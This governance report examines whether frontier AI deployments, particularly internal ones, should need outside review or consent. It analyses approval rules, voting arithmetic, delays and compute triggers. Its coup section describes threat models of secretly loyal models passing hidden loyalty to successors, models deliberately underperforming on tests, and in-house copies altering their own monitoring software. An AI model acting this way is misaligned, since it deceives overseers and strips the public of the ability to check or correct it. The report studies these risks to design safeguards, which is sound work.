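# Requiring wider review or consent before frontier AI is deployed at large scale

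## What large-scale deployment is, and what review and consent mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and whoever controls such a model decides how much work it does and on what. Some researchers and lawmakers want to require that a wider group review or agree to the plan before a company or government puts a large amount of frontier AI to use. The proposals differ on what should trigger this requirement, who belongs to the wider group, and what the group may do if it objects.

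### One model, many copies

Developers first train a model and then run it, which is called inference. In training, a company passes an enormous quantity of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. The company saves these weights in a file. In inference, computers load the file and calculate an output from an input such as a question or a half-written program. Both stages need computing power, or "compute", and the compute used to run finished models is called inference compute.

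Training a model takes far more compute than producing a single answer. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers, already took the majority of all AI compute because companies were serving so many users. As a rule of thumb, they wrote, the inference compute a deployment needs is roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of copies running at once.

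Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a developer that has paid for training once can run as many copies as its chips can support. Chips are physical objects that an outsider can in principle find and count, whereas weights and algorithms can be copied as easily as any other file. This is the main reason Sastry and colleagues give for starting with compute when designing oversight.

### Deployment that outsiders cannot see

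Deployment means putting an AI system to work on real tasks, whether for customers or inside the organisation that built it. Some laws define it more narrowly. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with the developer's own use separately (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European Union AI Act's coverage of in-house use as an open question, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model falls outside the Act.

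Internal deployment is the use of a system only within the organisation that developed it, including to build the next system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats a tool as in development while it is being built, and as deployed once it performs tasks and produces value for the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to any definition based on exclusive in-house access, since a company may also use the model it sells for its own most sensitive work. It defines internal deployment by task instead, and includes any model that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. The objection matters for anyone drafting a rule, because under an access test a developer could avoid the rule by opening the model to a handful of customers.

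Companies have new models internally before they release them, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Charnock and colleagues cite a more recent statement by Anthropic that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. Much of the time before release goes to testing, and even *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that warns about secret models, calls the testing a good thing.

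Developers also have a financial reason to hold a model back. Stix and colleagues argue that if a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer may earn more by using it than by selling access, and that selling access would give competitors the same tool. The size of the current gap between internal and public models is hard to establish. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relayed an Axios report of November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold systems more powerful than those available to the public. The report does not name the employees it relies on.

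When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must file their trial protocols before testing starts.

The internal version may also be less restricted than the public one. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research, and they can let an in-house system edit code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot is allowed to do. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test just before public release does nothing about misuse or misbehaviour during the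 months of internal use. It said developers should at a minimum test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely.

### A running example, and three forms of capacity

Later sections return to the following invented case. A developer owns 500,000 AI chips and has finished training a model that it has neither released nor announced. It now wants to run copies of that model on 150,000 of the chips to do its own AI research, without giving any customers access. The copies will propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and use the results to build the next model.

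The plan would increase the developer's capacity, or the amount of AI work it can run at once. Capacity depends on chips, models, and the people or systems that direct them. A rule-maker can look at it in three forms.

Compute is the easiest to state, and here it is 150,000 of 500,000 chips, or 30 per cent. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose a related figure, the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month. They concede that publishing it could reveal strategy or push rivals to shift more of their compute to internal research. They suggest giving sensitive figures to regulators in confidence.

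The next form is staff, which includes both people and AI copies. Stix and colleagues describe a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. This is conjecture about future systems, but it explains why regulators could soon learn very little from counting human staff. The number of copies that 150,000 chips can run depends on the model. A count of copies is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each one works before a person intervenes, because an assistant that waits for instructions every minute adds less capacity than an agent that works alone for days.

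The remaining form is control of safety-critical systems, those whose failure or misuse could do grave harm, such as a power grid or the software an AI developer uses to monitor its AI. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that developers will let in-house systems read, change and run code on the systems' own hardware, weights, training or oversight mechanisms, or on those of their successors, though when they wrote they had no public evidence of what developers allowed. A rule that counted only chips would miss this kind of control, because one copy with authority to alter the monitoring software could matter more than a thousand copies drafting documentation.

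### Notice, review, consent and veto

A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges the decision-maker to bring in others. The condition might be that a project uses a certain share of the developer's chips or that a model has a dangerous capability. Once it is met, the others' role can range from being notified to stopping the project.

A notice rule requires a developer to report information. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. In the invented case, the copies could have been working for weeks before the summary arrived.

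Review is a duty to let others examine the plan or the model and comment on it. President Trump ordered a voluntary form of federal review in June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials who found something alarming could tell the company, but the order would not give them the power to hold the model back. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory licence or preclearance.

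A consent rule requires a developer to wait until others agree. For example, an American company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, so if the agency does not respond, the drug stays off the market. What happens when officials do not respond deserves attention in any proposal, because a rule that lets the developer proceed unless officials object within 30 days can look like a consent rule but work quite differently when the officials are short of staff.

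A veto is one party's power to block an action even if everyone else favours it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Whether a consent rule creates vetoes depends on how it counts votes. Suppose five outside bodies must vote on the invented deployment. Two objectors cannot stop it if a majority is enough, but each of the five has a veto if consent must be unanimous.

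A power to halt lets the developer go ahead unless the government intervenes, whereas a consent rule requires the developer to persuade someone before starting. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release or use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrow power that only the Department of Commerce could use, and only by persuading a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, arise from one of three listed causes, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

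A decision right is a recognised power to approve, refuse or halt a given action. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators of frontier AI can currently inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and they do not call that control. They also want to see a stop power used, or tested under independent observation, before anyone relies on it. This is a demanding standard, and weaker duties are still useful, because a reviewer without a veto can find a fault the developer missed or persuade it to change the plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves begin with the modest request that each laboratory publish who can say no.

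### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

Notice, review and consent can all take effect before a deployment starts. The law can also leave the developer free to deploy and make it pay afterwards, either damages to people it has harmed or a penalty to the state. SB 53 leans this way, since a developer does not need a permit but faces civil penalties if it violates the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

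One reason to hold back on permits is that AI changes quickly and is poorly understood. Singer and his co-authors warn in a Carnegie Endowment report that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed. Permits also burden every deployment they cover, including the harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues record critics' further objections that licensing can shut out new competitors, concentrate power, and let the industry capture its regulator. Sastry and colleagues advise using compute-based controls only for risks that justify intervention in advance.

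Liability works best when injured people can trace the harm to its cause and the company can pay for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand.

The invented deployment may be only partly reversible. The developer could switch off the copies in an afternoon and return the chips to other work, and METR notes that stopping internal use ends the risks that arise from that use. But code the copies had already written would remain, as would any successor model they had helped to train, with any flaws the staff had missed. The value of seeking review or consent first therefore depends heavily on how much lasting change the copies could make before a person checked their work.

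### Who must agree today

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires outside approval for an internal deployment like the invented developer's move of its 150,000 chips. Who inside the company has to agree depends on rules that the company wrote and may change.

In public debate, a phrase such as "pre-deployment evaluation" may refer to a legal duty, a company's promise or a bill that has not passed, so this report treats mandatory rules, voluntary commitments and proposals separately. SB 53 is mandatory now, and New York's RAISE Act, which also calls for recurring summaries of internal-use risk, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The federal evaluation framework and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which leading AI companies agreed to police themselves, are voluntary. Members of Congress from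 both parties have proposed compulsory evaluations before deployment and mechanisms to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a law-firm overview from late 2026, lists none of these bills as law.

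## The argument for wider consent, premise by premise

Suppose someone wants the invented developer to get outside agreement before it moves 150,000 chips to its own research. They have to defend five claims:

1. A large block of AI capacity lets a few people do what once needed many people's cooperation.
2. The need for that cooperation was a check on abuse.
3. Nobody could undo some of the harms that might follow, so permission has to come first.
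4. The people who decide on a deployment gain if it goes ahead and bear only part of the loss if it goes wrong.
5. Adding approvers stops more bad deployments than good ones, and the delay is bearable.

A person could doubt the claims about cooperation and still want a consent rule, perhaps because they worry more about an AI system escaping its developer's control than about the developer. But any case for the rule depends on the claim about approvers, because if requiring more approvals mostly stops harmless projects, the rule may do more harm than good.

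### What a few people could do with an AI workforce

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the ministries, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this dependence could end with future AI systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in one day.

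The most direct way to misuse such a workforce is to make it openly obedient to one leader. Forethought imagines a company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests, but managers say this would harm productivity, so the company trains it to follow any legal instruction. In a military version, a head of state insists that new combat robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody decides what the robots should do if his orders break the law.

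An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive whose AI workforce builds the next model could tell it to make that model secretly loyal to the executive. That model could do the same to its successor, and an army might eventually buy one of these models. Forethought thinks this is very difficult at present, because developers can train only basic deception into a model, and doing so takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did that work, there might be no human colleagues involved who could notice it.

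A small group with much better AI than everyone else could gain a great advantage even if no army or ministry used its systems. Executives might demand unmonitored access to the best models, arguing that monitoring slows them down. They could also instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

The hypothetical deployment has several features that worry Forethought. No customer will see the model, and its copies will write the code for their successor. If fewer engineers read that code, one executive could more easily change what the successor is trained to do.

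Critics can fairly answer that this is a forecast. Forethought says that all these dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems that existed when it published in April 2025, and that obedient or secretly loyal systems are most dangerous once governments and armies use them. Competition may also keep any one company from getting far enough ahead. Since February 2024, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what language models can do, has changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

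Those short leads are evidence against a lasting gap between companies so far. But a ranking cannot include a model its developer has kept secret, and Forethought expects rising costs and automated AI research to leave fewer companies at the frontier. Even if no company pulls ahead, access could narrow to fewer people inside each one. The premise is plausible for future systems but weak for those of early 2025. Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup, so lawmakers would have to act on the forecast.

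### Whether people's cooperation was a good check

People who receive an illegal order can refuse it, resign or tell a journalist. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow such orders a crucial check on power throughout history. It adds that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A private army was also difficult to keep secret, because whoever wanted one had to recruit, train and equip many people, some of whom would talk.

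But the check has often failed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and says that a few battalions were sometimes enough if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So a plotter could succeed with the support of some soldiers and hesitation among the rest. Still, the plotter had to persuade or deceive the many people in those battalions, while an automated force might need only one person's order.

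Another objection is that AI could be a better check on coups than people were. Developers could train every copy to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and a copy would have no career or family that someone could threaten. Forethought recommends this training, and also recommends that developers configure AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup.

Training models to refuse might work well, but the people whom the refusals should restrain often control the training. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which would not refuse. It is also hard to specify how a model should behave in a constitutional crisis in which a court and a president disagree about what the law is. For these reasons, someone outside each developer needs to check how it trained its models.

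That argument supports outside review, but it supports requiring consent only if a developer might ignore a bad result. Forethought suggests that regulation could require companies to seek approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments, and that contracts could let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous ones.

### Why a single national project could make things worse

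Forethought warns that merging frontier development into one centralised project would raise the risk of a coup, even if the aim were to bring powerful companies' work under the government. Nobody outside the project would know enough to audit its models for secret loyalties, and auditors inside it might rely on AI systems that were themselves disloyal. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every system they used.

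Forethought accepts that centralisation could reduce racing between companies, allow more spending on safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal model weights. It concludes that governments should avoid centralising unless reducing other risks requires it. If they do centralise, it wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to share oversight.

A consent rule can require an agency to approve the plans of four companies while leaving all four in existence, each able to examine the others' products. That would no longer be true if the agency took over the companies' chips. Even an approval rule can go wrong if one official makes the decision, because that official could ask for private access to the model in return for approval.

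### Why permission would have to come first

A coup backed by AI might be permanent. Forethought points out that the new rulers could use AI systems to replace striking workers, and later their own supporters, and to stay in power indefinitely. Damages and fines would then be useless, because no independent court could impose them.

Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for several kinds of dangerous research. They focused on biological agents, new chemical substances and new pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Rules in these fields commonly call for risk evaluations and limit who may use the material, including inside the organisation that works with it. So there is precedent for controlling activities that never reach a customer. However, the comparison does not show that the hypothetical deployment is as dangerous as a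 pathogen, and most uses of AI are not.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. If a model can find new drugs, some patients will die while officials consider whether to let it run. Forethought wants powerful hacking tools used to secure critical systems before the tools spread more widely, and a slow consent rule could delay that work. The sensible response is to require consent only for deployments that could have lasting results, such as a successor model or control over weapons, and to rely on a power to halt the rest.

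A harder problem with requiring consent first is that reviewers who cannot find a secret loyalty in a model after deployment probably cannot find it beforehand either. But some safeguards work only if they are in place from the start. Forethought suggests that developers compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training, store it in several safe places and regularly compare it with the model in use to detect tampering. It also suggests that separate teams control separate stages of development and that several people review all the code. An approver can check for these measures without being able to tell what the model intends, and can withhold consent until the developer adopts them. An official who could only halt the project later might step in after someone had altered the code or the weights.

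### Who gains and who pays

A company can lose no more than it is worth, while a disaster can cost other people far more. Suppose a deployment has a 99 per cent chance of earning the developer $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The developer is worth $500 billion, so that is the most it can pay. Its expected gain is $9.9 billion and its expected loss is $5 billion, so it goes ahead. For society as a whole, the expected loss is $20 billion, which exceeds the expected gain, so the developer may be honest about the risk and still make the wrong decision.

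Stix and colleagues give a reason to think the private gain could be unusually large. A company that automates AI research can use the results to automate it further, so the leading company may pull further ahead, which they call a "winner takes all" dynamic. The people who would suffer from a loss of control, or from a company's unnoticed build-up of power, have no part in the decision.

However, a developer does not capture many of the benefits of its work. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, and other scientists can build on published results. If a successful deployment would give outsiders a further $20 billion of benefits, the expected benefit to society rises to $29.7 billion, which exceeds the expected loss. Economists would then expect the developer to deploy too little AI rather than too much. This result depends on how soon the benefits reach other people.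 An internal deployment gives outsiders little until the developer releases something, and the developer may have a financial reason to delay the release. The conflict of interest is therefore stronger for internal research than for an ordinary product launch.

Approvers also have lopsided incentives. An official who approves a project that ends in disaster can expect a public inquiry, while one who blocks a useful project may never hear about the people it would have helped. If officials worry more about the inquiry, they will refuse too often. A consent rule would replace one biased decision-maker with several whose biases differ, which is an improvement only if together they make fewer serious mistakes.

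Company leaders might still agree to such a rule in advance. Forethought observes that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in restraining whoever it turns out to be. These leaders could become much less willing to agree once one of them was clearly ahead.

### How the number of approvers changes the mistakes

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. They pass harmful plans and they block safe ones. Economists have a simple model of what happens when an organisation combines several such judgements, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, set it out for a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. This is k-of-n approval. If each member independently approves a given sort of project with probability p, the committee accepts it with probability

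h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The formula adds the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

Suppose a reviewer catches a harmful deployment plan with probability 0.6 and wrongly blocks a safe one with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may be better or worse. Then p is 0.4 for a harmful plan and 0.9 for a safe one.

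| Who must approve | Harmful plans passed | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 6.4% | 27.1% |

If all three reviewers must approve, a harmful plan passes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, but a safe plan passes with probability only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Requiring approval from two of the three stops more harmful plans and passes more safe ones than a single reviewer would. It stops only a few more harmful plans, though, because two reviewers will quite often miss the same one.

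*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every office in a chain approves it, with a polyarchy, where several firms decide separately and a project rejected by one can go to another. If reviewers apply the same standards in both, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Which does better depends on how common bad projects are and how much is lost when one is accepted.

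The premise that more approvers stop more bad deployments than good ones can be false if it refers to the number of deployments stopped. In a hypothetical set of 100 plans, ten of them harmful, a two-of-three majority passes about 3.5 of the harmful plans and blocks about 2.5 of the safe ones. Unanimity passes about 0.6 of the harmful plans and blocks about 24 of the safe ones, so it stops roughly three more harmful plans and 22 more safe ones than the majority rule.

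With these numbers, unanimity is still better than a majority if a harmful plan does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a safe plan does good. If only one plan in 100 is harmful, the harm has to be more than about 84 times the benefit. A permanent seizure of power would easily justify so strict a rule, but an ordinary software fault would not. Sah and Stiglitz find more generally that a committee should require more approvals when bad projects are more common or more harmful. They also find that the best number of approvals grows with the size of the committee, but more slowly than the committee does.

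Adding reviewers helps only up to a point. In the earlier case, ten plans in 100 are harmful. If a harmful plan does more than about 100 times as much harm as a safe plan does good, even the plans that all three reviewers approve do more harm than good on average. The panel should then refuse every plan until it has better tests. For the worst dangers, the quality of the tests matters more than whether there are two reviewers or three.

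Reviewers may also be less strict when they know that others will check the same plan. When reviewers in the model can choose how strict to be, Sah and Stiglitz find that each office in a hierarchy screens less strictly than a firm in a polyarchy, because a second office also examines the project. Suppose that each of the three reviewers now catches 50 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones. Unanimity would pass 12.5 per cent of harmful plans, about twice as many as before, though it would block only 14.3 per cent of safe ones. This relaxation is reasonable in the model because it lets through some good projects that stricter screening would block. But a government that assumed each reviewer would be as strict as a sole reviewer could overestimate how many harmful plans unanimity would stop.

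Requiring unanimity could also weaken review if approvers vote strategically. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) models juries whose members vote this way, and gives a condition under which a unanimity rule is biased towards convicting the innocent. On an approval panel, similarly, one member's vote changes the result only if all the others have said yes. A member who reasons this way may decide that the others must have seen reassuring evidence and put aside her own doubt. If everyone does this, the panel may pass a plan that each member would have refused alone. Panels could reduce the problem by having members write down their reasons before they see the votes or discuss the case.

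### When every reviewer reads the same report

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but they will not if they all rely on the developer's account of its own system.

Suppose the developer's report leaves out the crucial fault in 30 per cent of harmful plans, so that no one who relies on the report can find it. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent of harmful plans overall, and so catches about 86 per cent of those the report describes properly. Three reviewers who must all agree would then pass 30.2 per cent of harmful plans, compared with 6.4 per cent when they worked independently. A hundred reviewers would still pass 30 per cent. If their false alarms remain independent, three reviewers still block 27.1 per cent of safe plans, the same share as before. Their improvement over a single reviewer in stopping harmful plans, however, is less than a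 third of what independent reviewers would have achieved.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a general version of this for majority verdicts. The classical theory of juries implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That theory assumes that jurors are independent given the facts, whereas Dietrich and List assume that they are independent given the evidence. As their jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that. They reason that if you know a defendant is guilty and ten jurors have voted to acquit, you should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence must be very misleading.

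Secret ballots and separate offices do not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who share evidence, concepts or methods can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Three institutes that run the same test will all miss whatever it cannot detect. The encyclopedia also warns that people who are usually right may be usually wrong about some kinds of case, such as when an honest-looking witness lies. Reviewers who are right 60 per cent of the time on average might therefore be right much less often about a developer that is trying to deceive them.

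A rule-maker can address this by giving the approvers different sources of evidence. One could run its own tests on the model, another could inspect the training data and code, and a third could interview staff in confidence. Forethought wants auditors to have full access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and its history, because secret loyalties may be impossible to find without that access. One reviewer with such access may be more useful than three more who read only the developer's summary.

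### What a thirty-day wait costs

A review also takes time. Thirty days is a useful period to consider because it is the limit in the voluntary federal order of June 2026.

The median leading model has held first place for seven weeks, so a developer that waited thirty days could lose about 60 per cent of its time in front. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the capabilities index, reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, and thirty days would have been roughly a third of that. Only GPT-4 led for long enough that a month's wait would have made little difference. It held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023.

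The delay looks smaller when measured in capability. Frontier models have gained about 15 points a year on the index since April 2024, or a little over one point every 30 days. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points since January 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A month's wait hurts a company that wants to be first much more than a user who wants a good model.

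The comparison with time in the lead is limited because it describes individual models. A company can overtake its own model, so companies may have stayed in front for longer than seven weeks. A developer can also start the review early. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months, so a 30-day review would have fitted into that time without affecting the launch. Starting early is harder for internal deployment, where the developer may want to begin as soon as training ends, but it could still submit its plan and safeguards while training continues. In the invented case, the chips could go on running the older model during the review, and the developer would lose only the extra work that the new one would have done.

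For frontier AI, simultaneous review seems clearly better than sequential review. If three approvers each take 30 days and work one after another, the developer waits 90 days, almost as long as o1 led the index. If they work at the same time, the developer waits 30. Sequential review saves some effort because a plan that fails early never reaches the remaining reviewers, but a safe plan in the earlier example would still need 2.7 reviews on average rather than three. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee loses the least time because its members work simultaneously, and that delay does more harm when competitors can act in the meantime, as in a patent race.

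Refusing a safe plan does more harm than delaying it, and the lost benefits are a serious objection to requiring unanimity. But most developers would apply again. If they could take the same plan to a second independent panel, two rounds of unanimous review would block 7.3 per cent of safe plans, compared with 27.1 per cent after one round, but the share of harmful plans that passed would rise from 6.4 to 12.4 per cent. A better rule would require the developer to change the plan or produce new evidence before applying again, and would show the new panel why the first one refused.

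### Rivals who do not wait

A careful developer may ask why it should wait if its competitors do not. A consent rule could make the world more dangerous if the least careful company reaches the next stage of AI first because more careful developers waited.

For competitors in the same country, the obvious remedy is to apply the rule to all of them, so that every company loses the same 30 days. The number of panels also matters. If five developers each want to make the same harmful use of AI, and each goes to its own panel of three independent reviewers who must all agree, the chance that at least one panel approves is 28 per cent. The chance would be 6.4 per cent if a single panel ruled on that kind of use for everyone. If one of the five developers needs no approval, the harmful use goes ahead whatever the panels decide.

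Foreign developers are a harder problem, because a national law may not reach them. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have followed seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. One 30-day review would take up a seventh of the average gap, or about a quarter of the smallest, so an American developer could complete one without falling behind. But if it had to pause for four such reviews in a year while Chinese developers did not, the delays would add up to about four months and could close the smallest gap.

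This is a good reason to keep the trigger high, so that only a few deployments a year need consent, but a weaker reason to have no rule. The gap may be larger or smaller among models that companies keep secret, and a lead has little value to the public if the leader uses it for the kind of deployment that the rule would have stopped.

### Approvers who serve someone else

The usual objection to regulators is that the industry they supervise will capture them. In the three-reviewer example, the harm from capture depends on the voting rule. Suppose one reviewer approves whatever the developer sends. If approval must be unanimous, the other two still have to agree, and 16 per cent of harmful plans pass. If two votes are enough, the developer needs only one more, and 64 per cent pass, which is much worse than with a single honest reviewer.

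But a rival company could also capture a reviewer and have them refuse every plan. Unanimity would then block all plans, safe or harmful, while the two-of-three rule would still work, passing 16 per cent of harmful plans and blocking 19 per cent of safe ones. Unanimity therefore protects the public better than a majority rule when a reviewer is too friendly to the developer, but it leaves the developer more exposed to a hostile reviewer.

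Reviewers may also fail without any bad intent, because the developer knows much more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how legislatures and courts have handled a similar problem with government agencies, which know more than their supervisors and may drift from their purpose. Courts often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was right, but they can check that it gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence on record. Public consultation can also supply facts the agency lacked. A consent rule could put the same duties on the approvers. This would make it harder to hide a favour to the industry or an unjustified refusal, though well-written reasons can still be wrong.

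The greatest danger is an approver who also holds political power. A president who wanted to misuse AI could appoint friendly reviewers, demand exclusive access to the models or persuade a legislature to repeal the rule. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it recommends. But it argues that a leader cannot unilaterally change some of them, such as the terms of a company's contract with the government, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions. It also expects that many potential plotters would act only if they already had easy access to the means.

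## Triggers set by amount: compute, running copies and staff

A consent rule that covered every use of a model would overwhelm the approvers, so the rule needs a test for which deployments need their approval. The simplest test is size, because an official can count chips without working out what a model can do or what its owner intends. But a developer can rearrange its chips to stay under a limit, and much of the difficulty in writing this kind of trigger is preventing that.

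### More compute, more signatures

In an appendix to its study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought suggests that developers apply stricter safeguards to internal activities that use a lot of compute. These projects could require sign-off from more people and closer review. Forethought reasons that a large project is more likely to produce a secretly loyal model that nobody else can detect, or a powerful model without guardrails.

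Size is also a useful trigger because purpose is hard to judge. A developer could train its AI researchers to refuse all work on secretly loyal models, but an honest auditor may have to build one to test whether an audit would catch it. Forethought suggests either allowing such work by default and logging it for later review, or having the AI refuse until several people approve. A developer could choose between these by size, logging the auditor's small experiment but requiring approval from several people to run the same experiment on a third of the company's chips.

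The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, gave similar advice about public compute in 2022, when an American task force was designing the National AI Research Resource, a facility that would give academic researchers compute and data. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, recommended more review for projects that received more compute. Researchers with a small allocation would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the facility would make spot checks. A project with a large allocation would go through an extended review. It might also have to accept an outside audit, or open its model to a few dozen researchers first and pay anyone who found a flaw.

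Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the boundaries between tiers as a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the best existing models. The boundaries would differ by field, since a leading protein-folding model needs much less compute than a leading language model.

A public facility can enforce its review by denying compute to researchers who refuse it. A private developer, like the hypothetical one here, allocates chips to itself, so extra signatures provide little check if all the signers report to the executive running the project.

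Compute is a poor guide to some dangers. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. It normally looks for molecules that are safe to take, but when researchers had it search for poisons instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates within six hours. A compute threshold set for frontier language models would not have covered MegaSyn, so rule-makers worried about such tools need other triggers as well.

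### Shares and absolute amounts

A share trigger depends on the proportion of a developer's compute that one project takes:

share = project compute ÷ total compute.

An absolute trigger depends only on how much compute the project uses. Suppose a rule requires outside consent if a project uses at least 20 per cent of the developer's chips, or at least 100,000 chips (both limits are invented). The hypothetical developer plans to use 150,000 of its 500,000 chips, or 30 per cent, for AI research, so the project meets both triggers.

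If managers split the plan into four projects of 37,500 chips, each uses 7.5 per cent of the developer's chips and meets neither trigger, though the same copies are doing the same work. If the developer instead leaves the plan undivided and buys another 500,000 chips, the project's share falls to 15 per cent, below the limit, with no loss of computing power.

| Case | Project chips | Total chips | Share | 20% trigger | 100,000-chip trigger |
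|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 150,000 | 500,000 | 30% | Met | Met |
| One of four parts | 37,500 | 500,000 | 7.5% | Not met | Not met |
| After the fleet doubles | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 15% | Not met | Met |
| A smaller developer | 30,000 | 60,000 | 50% | Met | Not met |

The absolute trigger still works after the fleet doubles, but it misses the project that uses half the chips at the smaller developer. The people who run that project control as much computing power as the rest of the company combined. To prevent this kind of imbalance, Forethought says that no one team or small group of executives should have much more powerful AI research capabilities than anyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

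A rule therefore needs both triggers. The share trigger needs a floor, perhaps 10,000 chips. Otherwise, a start-up with 100 chips would have to seek consent to use 20 of them.

The total in the share calculation needs a careful definition, because a developer could inflate it with idle or obsolete chips. It also matters whether the total includes chips that serve customers. If 300,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips serve customers, the research project uses 30 per cent of all the chips but 75 per cent of those left for internal work.

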